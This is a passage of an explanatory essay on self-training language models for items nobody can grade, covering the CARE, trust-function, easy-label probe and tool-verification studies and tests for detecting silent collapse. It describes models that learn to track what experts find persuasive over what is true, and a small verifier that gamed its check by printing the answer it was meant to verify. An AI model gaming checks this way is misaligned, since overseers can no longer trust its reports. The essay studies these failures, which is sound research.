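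The next step was to ask which wrong labels are most worth correcting. For each question, Wang and colleagues calculated the group-relative advantages of the sampled answers twice, once with the true answer (*A*) and once with the voted one (*Ã*). The distance between the two,

√Σ (*A_i* − *Ã_i*)²,

measures how far the voted label distorts the update. If the vote is right, the distance is 0. Suppose instead that six of eight samples share a wrong answer. The distance is 5.66 if the other two samples are both correct and 2.83 if neither is. In the second case, the true label gives all eight samples the same reward, so the question has no effect on training. Buying a label for an item that the model never solves only cancels a wrong lesson.

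A developer cannot calculate this distance before buying the label. The method, CARE, therefore trains two small classifiers that take as input the model's activations, the spread of its answers and their lengths. One estimates whether the vote is right, and CARE keeps the voted labels for the questions with the most reliable votes. The other estimates the distance for the remaining questions. CARE buys true labels where this estimate is highest and drops the other questions. It also uses the purchased labels to keep training both classifiers.

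The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests when CARE bought labels for 20% of the questions.

| Model size (parameters) | Voted labels only | True labels for a random 20% | CARE, chosen 20% | True labels for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| 4 billion | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 8 billion | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

True labels for a random fifth of the questions did not prevent collapse, even though those questions came from the same range as the rest. Models trained only on those labels did better than models that also trained on votes for the other four fifths, which suggests that a modest share of trusted labels can fail to outweigh many wrong ones.

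CARE's advantage comes partly from dropping questions, not only from buying the right labels. The 4-billion-parameter model did best when a quarter of the questions kept their votes, which left more than half out of the training. The random-20% comparison dropped none.

Buying labels also assumes that somebody can supply them. In this case the true answers already existed, and the researchers revealed them on request. If nobody can judge the items in a pool, money can't buy their true labels. Experts may still give answers when asked, and this can be worse than getting none. If they miss the gap in a polished proof, for example, their wrong label enters the training as a trusted one, and CARE's classifiers learn from it too.

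DE-Venus includes a similar procedure, which discards questions the model has probably mastered, uses votes to label those of medium uncertainty, and sends the most uncertain ones to people. It therefore needs human labels for these hard questions, which a developer with trusted labels only for easy questions doesn't have.

A few well-chosen labels can have a large effect when people do know the answers. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used internal coherence maximization to infer how people in 13 countries answer survey questions. They then added human answers for the three countries where the method did worst.

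1. Run the search without human labels.
2. Find the question whose label the model considers least probable in view of the others.
3. Ask a person for the answer and fix it, so that the search cannot change it.
4. Run the search again.

They did this once in each of four cross-validation runs, for four human labels per country. "Active learning" in the table is a standard alternative for choosing the questions.

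| Country | Least certain questions | Random questions | Active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 76% | 61% | 72% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 54% | 54% |
| Nigeria | 70% | 42% | 37% |

Accuracy for Nigeria was more than 30 points higher than in the search without human labels. Fixed labels seem to matter much more than the starting labels of the original method, which the search could overwrite. These effect sizes are very uncertain, though, because they come from three countries and a single random seed.

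For all three countries, the coherence score fell while accuracy rose, so the search had previously found labels that were more coherent but less accurate. Mahbub and colleagues also report that when two sets of example labels were equally accurate, the more coherent set led to better predictions on new questions, by about eight points on two surveys.

On hard items, asking an expert about the least certain label has the same weakness as CARE. In the earlier example with six arguments, the least certain label in the "persuasive" column belongs to the clumsy but correct proof, which the model labels invalid with 75% confidence. Setting that label to "valid" would lower the column's score from about −43 to about −100, far below the score of the correct labeling. But the column follows what experts find persuasive, so an expert would confirm the wrong label.

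### A filter trained on easier problems

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) comes closer to the case of easy seeds. A *trust function* is a small network that uses a model's activations at the end of an answer to predict whether the answer is correct. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train it on one labeled dataset and apply it to the model's answers on another. They then train a student model, usually a larger one, on the most trusted answers.

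For mathematics, they trained the function on MATH, a widely used set of problems, and applied it to the harder OMNI-MATH. Only 69% of the answers it kept were correct, compared with at least 95% in their other main settings. Poor ranking is probably not the reason. A common measure of ranking is *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC was 0.83 on OMNI-MATH and 0.84 in another mathematics setting where 95% of the kept answers were correct, although the two settings used different models.

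A more likely explanation is that there were fewer correct answers to find. Suppose a filter accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are correct, 89% of the accepted ones will be correct. If only a tenth are correct, that share falls to 47%. The labels can therefore be much worse on hard items even if the filter accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rates as on easy ones.

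The students learned well despite these errors. In the case closest to self-training, training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own answers raised its score on competition problems from 18.9% to 27.4%, compared with 28.4% for true labels. Randomly chosen answers raised it to 26.8% and the model's most confident answers to 27.3%, so the trust function contributed little here. It helped more when the answers came from a much weaker model.

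Uzunoğlu and colleagues also repeated the process with chess puzzles, using each student to label the training data for a larger one. The final student, with 14 billion parameters, solved 48.2% of the test puzzles, compared with 44.1% for a student of the same size trained directly on the smallest model's labels. This is encouraging for repeated labeling, but the labeled puzzles came from the same source as the unlabeled ones.

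Three further limits matter for hard items. The function became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. In chess it preferred easier puzzles, so it may leave the hardest items in a pool unlabeled. And choosing how much trust to require takes some labels from the new pool. If *n* labeled items from that pool pass a given threshold and a share *r* of their pseudo-labels is wrong, the true error rate among accepted labels is, with probability 1 − *δ*, at most

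*r* + √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*).

A developer needs about 150 labeled items above the threshold to keep this below 10% with 95% confidence, even if all the items' pseudo-labels are correct.

### Easy labels combined with coherence

EasyRL used only easy trusted labels, but its hard problems had no deliberately misleading features. Canavan and colleagues tested easy labels on data with such features. They assumed a developer has a pretrained language model, labeled examples of a much easier task, and unlabeled examples of the hard task. Each method had to give every hard statement a truth score without writing out its reasoning.

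They compared few-shot prompts with linear probes, the small classifiers that read a model's activations. The probe trained only on easy labels learned from statements about which of two numbers is larger. Their combined method added its training loss to that of contrast-consistent search, which looks for a probe that gives confident and opposite answers to a statement and its negation:

(contrast-consistent loss on the hard statements) + *λ* · (error on the number comparisons).

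The coherence term was meant to find features that matter in the hard data, and the easy labels were meant to rule out the irrelevant ones.

Canavan and colleagues also combined 128 or 256 probes into *ensembles*, weighting the probes in two ways. Some ensembles used random directions in the activations, and others used the directions along which the activations vary most.

- **By consensus.** They added the probes one at a time. A probe counted positively if it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the hard statements. Otherwise they reversed its answers.
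- **By performance on the easy set.** A probe's weight was proportional to exp[(AUROC − 0.5)/0.1], where the AUROC is measured on the number comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore counts about 55 times as much as one that guesses.

#### Features more salient than truth

In the first set of tests, the task was to identify which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. The prompt also mentioned a professor whose answer matched one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation in one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. The effect seems to depend on how salient the feature is.

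Features that occur naturally in text caused even clearer failures. When prompted to judge whether political statements were factually correct, every method except ensembles of the directions with the most variation sorted them by political leaning instead. When prompted to identify sexually explicit news comments, every method except bootstrapped few-shot prompting tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, so no method avoided both mistakes.

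The easy labels gave little protection. One likely reason is that number comparisons don't mention professors or politics. A probe that combines "true" with "the professor agrees" may do just as well on them as one that measures only truth, so the second term of the loss does not favor either one.

#### Unbalanced data

In real use, nearly all the hard items may belong to one class. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of computer commands, mostly safe with a few malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained solely on number comparisons had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, because it never used the unbalanced data, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

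This is the study's best result for easy labels, and it counts against combining them with coherence. With the larger model, the combined loss and the ensembles weighted by the easy set all did worse than the easy labels alone. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the unsupervised methods did poorly on the commands even with balanced training data, partly because of salient features such as answer length.

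On school mathematics, contrast-consistent search worked at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were right, but much worse when every solution was right. One would expect it to fail whether the solutions were all wrong or all right. Before training, the method averages the activations of the "yes" versions of all statements and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "no" versions. If every solution is wrong, every "yes" version is false and every "no" version is true, so the subtraction should remove most of the information about truth. Canavan and colleagues call the result surprising and do not explain it.

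#### Questions without a definite answer

The last dataset mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, which have no objectively correct label. A good method should give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling ones to the politics. If *G* stands for the mathematics scores and *P* for the political ones, the measure of success was

½ Var(*G*) / [½ Var(*G*) + ½ Var(*P*) + ¼ (mean of *G* − mean of *P*)²].

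This measure is close to 1 if nearly all the variation comes from the mathematics and exactly 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every method that was unsupervised or trained on easy examples scored below 0.6, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. Some methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics. According to Canavan and colleagues, bootstrapped few-shot prompting eventually labeled all politically liberal answers correct. A confidence threshold would not have kept such labels out of the training set.

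All of these methods were probes or prompts that left the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning on easy labels might work better or worse. The probes also relied on labels that a real developer would lack. Canavan and colleagues chose which layer to read by its accuracy on labeled mathematics problems, and for the unsupervised probes they used true labels to decide which end of the scale meant "true". The number comparisons were also very different from the hard tasks, so easy examples of the same task might have anchored the probes better.

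### What an easy anchor can exclude

A small calculation of the combined loss, using invented values, shows where easy labels help. Suppose a developer wants to label proofs as valid or invalid, and training could produce any of three rules. The seeds include valid arguments with absurd conclusions, such as the one about flying salmon.

| Rule | Error on easy seeds | Coherence loss on hard proofs | Total with *λ* = 0 | Total with *λ* = 1 | Total with *λ* = 100 |
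|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion sounds true | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 90.02 |
| An expert would be persuaded | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 5.08 |
| The argument is valid | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 5.10 |

Without the seeds, the worst rule wins because it is the most coherent. Even a small weight on the seeds helps by eliminating that rule. But the other two rules make the same errors on the seeds, so their totals differ by 0.02 however large *λ* is. That difference comes entirely from the coherence term, which here favors the wrong rule.

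The other ways of anchoring have the same problem. An ensemble gives equal weight to two predictors with the same AUROC on the easy set. Reserving a share of each batch for trusted labels corrects neither rule more than the other. A trust function trained on easy proofs learns to recognize answers that experts marked as correct, which is consistent with both rules.

Widening the range of easy seeds can still eliminate some wrong rules. The left-to-right rule fits the three arithmetic seeds only because none of them has a multiplication after an addition. Adding 2 + 3 × 4 = 14, which anyone can check, would eliminate it. No easy proof can eliminate the rule "an expert would be persuaded", because that rule gives wrong labels only when experts misjudge a proof, and experts judge the easy ones correctly.

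## Detecting the failure when hard items cannot be graded

If trusted easy labels cannot rule out a wrong rule in advance, a developer would want to notice when a model has learned one. Published experiments make this look easier than it is, because the researchers had the true answers to the hard items, and many used them to make decisions during the experiments as well as to score the results.

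### Decisions that use the answers

The decision to stop training is one example. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on majority votes, accuracy rose to a peak and then collapsed, while the reward kept rising. A developer who could plot accuracy would stop near the peak, but one who sees only the reward has no reason to stop. Wang and colleagues found that the accuracy of the pseudo-labels started falling before the model's test performance dropped sharply. This gives an earlier warning, but measuring pseudo-label accuracy also requires true labels.

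Choosing which saved version (*checkpoint*) of the model to keep raises the same problem. Wang and colleagues define the goal of their method as the performance of the best checkpoint, and identifying that checkpoint requires labels. Using labels to choose a checkpoint is normal practice when they exist. *Heimdall* (2025), which trained a model to check mathematical solutions, kept the checkpoint that did best on the 2024 problems of an American competition and tested it on the 2025 problems. Using the same small test both to choose a checkpoint and to report its score would inflate the score. If ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 40% and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 54% on average on 30 problems. Real checkpoints resemble one another, so the inflation is usually smaller.

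Choosing a threshold or prompt also requires labels. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With a standard prompt, a Llama model recognized 5.4% of the proposals that experts had judged unsound and 100% of the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, the figures were 55.6% and 74.4%. Without the experts' labels, a developer could see that the prompts gave different verdicts but not which were better.

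The last decision is which method to publish. Schröder (2026) is unusually open about this in *The Frontier Must Grow*, which reports four series of experiments on teaching a small model to predict what computer programs print. All four used the same exam, and Schröder chose each new design after seeing the overall results of the previous series. The fourth series met its preset success criterion on that exam but missed it on a fresh one, although accuracy there still roughly doubled.

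A developer with an ungradable pool can copy the settings that worked in a paper, but that assumes they also suit the harder items.

### Why validation on easy items can look fine

A developer can still grade easy items after every round, but this may reveal little, as the invented figures below show. The pool has three tiers of equal size, and the developer sees only the columns for easy items and agreement.

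| Round | Easy items kept out of training | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Agreement between samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 85% | 60% | 40% | 66% |
| 1 | 97% | 88% | 66% | 42% | 74% |
| 2 | 98% | 90% | 64% | 36% | 83% |
| 3 | 98% | 90% | 58% | 27% | 90% |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 50% | 18% | 95% |

Average accuracy over the three tiers peaks at 65% after round 1 and falls to 52% by round 4. The developer sees good results on easy items and steadily rising agreement, so would probably keep the model from round 4. On tier 3, that model is right less than half as often as the one from round 1.

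A fall in accuracy on easy items is still a useful sign of empty agreement, but accuracy won't necessarily fall if the model has learned a wrong rule that fits those items. Easy items kept out of training are better for this check than the seeds, which the model may have memorized.

### What the other warning signals can miss

*Self-agreement* rises both when a model improves and when it settles on a wrong consensus, so its overall level is a poor way to tell them apart. The spread of answers across the pool is more informative. If the answer 1 wins the vote on 2% of problems in one round and 30% in the next, something has gone wrong. But this check catches only one kind of collapse. When Ding kept a small network's answers balanced, the network still collapsed in another way, unrelated to the task.

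Ding also tried to predict collapse without labels, based on how strongly training on one problem would, at the start, affect the others. The predictions ranked the runs by risk but underestimated how often they would collapse. The predictions were right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse.

A test of *stability across restarts* reruns the whole loop with different random choices and compares the labels. If two runs disagree on 20% of the items, at least one of them is wrong on each of those items, so the worse run has an error rate of at least 10%. Agreement between runs does not bound the error rate, because an error that comes from the seed examples or from pretraining can recur in every run.

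Training several times from different random starts can reveal a competing rule if the rule learned varies by chance between runs. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with Alice, whether a probe copied her wrong answers on texts about companies depended on its random starting weights. Comparing the probes would have drawn attention to those texts, but it would not have shown which probes were right.

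Some instability is harmless. When Schröder retrained four models on identical data with new random seeds, average accuracy barely changed (16.9% against 16.7%), but between 4% and 6% of the exam items switched between right and wrong. So a developer should compare several runs with different seeds before treating a changed label as a sign of a problem.

*Disagreement between different models* can reveal mistakes that one model makes every time. It is tempting to go further and estimate the error rate from it. For yes-or-no labels, two models that each err independently on a share *e* of items disagree on

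*d* = 2*e*(1 − *e*)

of them, so one could measure *d* and solve for *e*. Suppose, however, that both models make the same mistake on 30% of the items and err independently on 10% of the rest. They disagree on 12.6% of the items, which gives an estimated error rate of about 7%. The true rate is 37%.

*Contradiction checks* also show the minimum number of errors. If 50 separate pairs of labels contradict each other, at least 50 labels are wrong. But the developer has to know which labels conflict, and a model can pass by rejecting two opposite conclusions. It may also pass if it applies a wrong rule consistently.

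Any of these signals becomes less useful once the loop trains on it. Majority-vote training rewards agreement, and internal coherence maximization repairs contradictions, so high agreement or few contradictions afterward may show only that the optimization worked. A developer could keep some consistency rules out of the loop and use them only as a test, but this would catch only the errors those rules happen to expose.

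### The difficulty-ladder test

A more direct approach is to pretend that some gradable items are ungradable.

1. Divide the items that people can grade into tiers of difficulty.
2. Give the loop trusted labels for the easiest tier only, and withhold the labels for the middle tiers.
3. Fix every setting in advance, including when to stop, and run the loop.
4. Grade the model's labels on the middle tiers.
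5. Use the trend to estimate accuracy on the tiers that nobody can grade.

If accuracy on three withheld tiers is 95%, 90% and 85%, a straight line predicts 80% on the next one. With 400 graded items in a tier, each measurement has a margin of error of only three or four percentage points. The extrapolation is much less certain, since it assumes that the tiers are evenly spaced in difficulty for the model and that the trend continues above the last one. The developer also has to avoid adjusting the settings and retesting, because the middle tiers would then become another set of tuning labels.

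Schröder's results show another problem that can arise in choosing the tiers. The original exam contained 889 programs that the starting model had failed to predict in four attempts. After one round of training, the number of correct answers rose from 12 to between 92 and 131. On a new exam whose items were not selected for failure, the first round raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points on items the starting model had missed but fell by 37.1 points on items it had answered correctly. The original exam could hardly show such losses because it contained almost no items that the starting model could already answer. A developer who defines "hard" as "the model got it wrong" will see a similar false improvement.

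Success on gradable tests can also be a poor predictor of success at work that takes more judgment. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

The ladder test fails completely if the intended rule and the learned rule differ only above the highest gradable tier. A model that has learned the rule "an expert would be persuaded" scores 100% on every gradable tier, so extending the straight line gives a prediction of 100% on the next tier. If experts are wrong about 40% of the proofs in that next tier, the model's real accuracy is 60%. Adding more gradable tiers doesn't help, because a tier counts as gradable only if experts judge it correctly.

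A variant of the test comes somewhat closer to this problem. A developer could take the seed labels from beginners, on items beginners judge correctly, and have experts grade items beginners often get wrong. This would show whether the model had learned what is true or what a beginner would believe. The developer would still have to assume that a model that doesn't copy beginners' mistakes won't copy experts' mistakes either. I think this assumption is the weakest step, because pretraining text contains far more corrections of beginners than of experts.

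### Checks from outside the model

Some tasks have evidence that doesn't depend on the opinion of the model or an expert. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds such evidence to majority voting.

1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. A second language model, the verifier, reads each solution and writes a short program that recomputes the answer from the original problem.
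3. An interpreter runs the program. If the result matches the solution's answer, that answer gets several votes (five in the best setting for one model) instead of one.
4. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label.

Liao and colleagues report that the majority answer is wrong much more often as questions get harder, so checks matter most on the hardest ones. The table shows accuracy on 500 mathematics problems for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

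| Difficulty level | Before training | Plain votes | Votes with code checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| 2 | 33.0% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 69.7% | 72.0% |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 47.0% | 49.0% |

The checks added almost nothing on the two easiest levels and about two points on each of the others. On a harder set of 30 competition problems, accuracy was 15.8% with plain votes, 18.3% with a verifier that could not run code and 20.8% with one that could. Running code therefore accounted for about half of the gain.

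Item E from the invented arithmetic pool shows why the gains are not larger. An interpreter follows the usual order of operations, so it computes 20 − 2 × (7 − 3) as 12 even if the model usually answers 72. But if 61 of 64 samples give 72 and three give 12, the three verified samples count for only 15 votes, and 72 still wins. With five votes per verified sample and two possible answers, the correct answer needs more than a sixth of the samples to win.

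Counting only verified answers would fix this example, but it worked less well in practice because the verifier was right only about 73% of the time. Training with a still smaller verifier gave worse results than training with plain voting. That verifier often wrote a program that printed the answer it was supposed to check.

Code checks helped far more on knights-and-knaves puzzles, where the verifier translated each solution into logical constraints for a solver. Accuracy was 52.1% before training, 48.6% after training on plain votes and 78.5% after training on verified votes.

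Schröder takes every label from an interpreter. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model writes programs in the language Lua and predicts each program's output four times. If any prediction is wrong, Schröder adds the program to the training set with its true output as the label. In each round, a fresh copy of the original model is trained on the whole set and then writes the next programs.

| Programs in the training set | Accuracy on the fresh exam |
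|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| 300 | 8.7% |
| 900 | 13.8% |
| 2,100 | 16.7% |

This selection rule is nearly the opposite of the one in self-training. A loop that trains on the model's own answers has to avoid items on which the model is unreliable. Schröder's loop selects those items, because the interpreter supplies the right answer even when the model never finds it. Earlier versions that rewarded the model's own attempts instead of training on the interpreter's output improved exam scores little or not at all.

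The benefit of repeated rounds is less clear, because a single round of training on 2,100 programs written by the original model reached 14.6%, and the 2.1-point difference could be due to chance. The skill is also narrow. The original model answered at least 47.3% of the exam when it could reason before answering, and similar loops showed no gain on larger programming tasks.

A machine can provide an outside check on questions such as what a program prints, whether code passes its tests, whether a calculation is right, or whether a formal proof follows the rules of logic. A proof checker would even distinguish a valid argument from one that only persuades experts, since polished writing has no effect on it. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original. No such tool can check an argument that nobody can formalize, or determine which research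 project is worth doing.

### When expert opinion is the only yardstick

Research judgment is a current example. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60% of the time.

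Before discussion, the researchers agreed on 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. Among strongly confident judgments after discussion, agreement was 68%. Some of that improvement probably reflects better judgment. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work, and discussion can correct both. But self-training also uses agreement and confidence to select pseudo-labels, and people, like models, can agree on a wrong answer. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. A commenter on *TASTE* at the online forum LessWrong doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

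Reversing the order of two proposals, a check that requires no labels, changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models that changed more tended to agree less with the researchers. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions, like the researchers', were not to focus on this. Reversing the order would not have revealed this error, because a model can apply the same wrong rule in either order. Baig and colleagues could identify it because they had the researchers' preferences to compare with.

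Other measures of research judgment also depend on what people think or do. *TastyBench* uses the rate at which a paper gains citations, which its authors suspect is flawed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' proposals with the work that a research community later pursued. A model could do well on either by predicting what researchers find attractive, even when those researchers are wrong.

### Unknown answers and indefinite ones

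Some hard items have a correct answer that nobody knows yet, such as whether a long proof contains a gap. Others have no definite answer, such as which of two political values matters more. The disagreements in *TASTE* include both kinds. Baig and colleagues trace 23% of them to different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will work, which an experiment might settle. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently, and there may be no correct weights.

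A labeler should give a probability when it doesn't know the answer, and keep the item for later grading. If it gives 70% to each of a hundred claims, about 70 of them should turn out to be true. Until an item is graded, it should stay out of the training set or carry a soft label.

An indefinite item needs a separate label because no later discovery will settle it. The labeler can mark it "no definite answer" or ask what standard to judge it by. For example, "Which proposal is better?" may become answerable if it is restated as "Which is more likely to produce a working method within four months?"

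A probability of 50% does not distinguish the two cases. Canavan and colleagues built fully supervised models for comparison, training probes to output 0.5 for political value judgments and using the word "indeterminate" in few-shot prompts, which preserves the distinction. Both approaches required someone to say which items were indefinite. The methods without that information were often as confident about politics as about mathematics.

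Easy seeds can supply some of this information, since people who cannot solve hard problems can still recognize that many questions of taste have no definite answer. A developer would also need seeds that look difficult but have definite answers, so that the model does not learn to mark every difficult question as indefinite.
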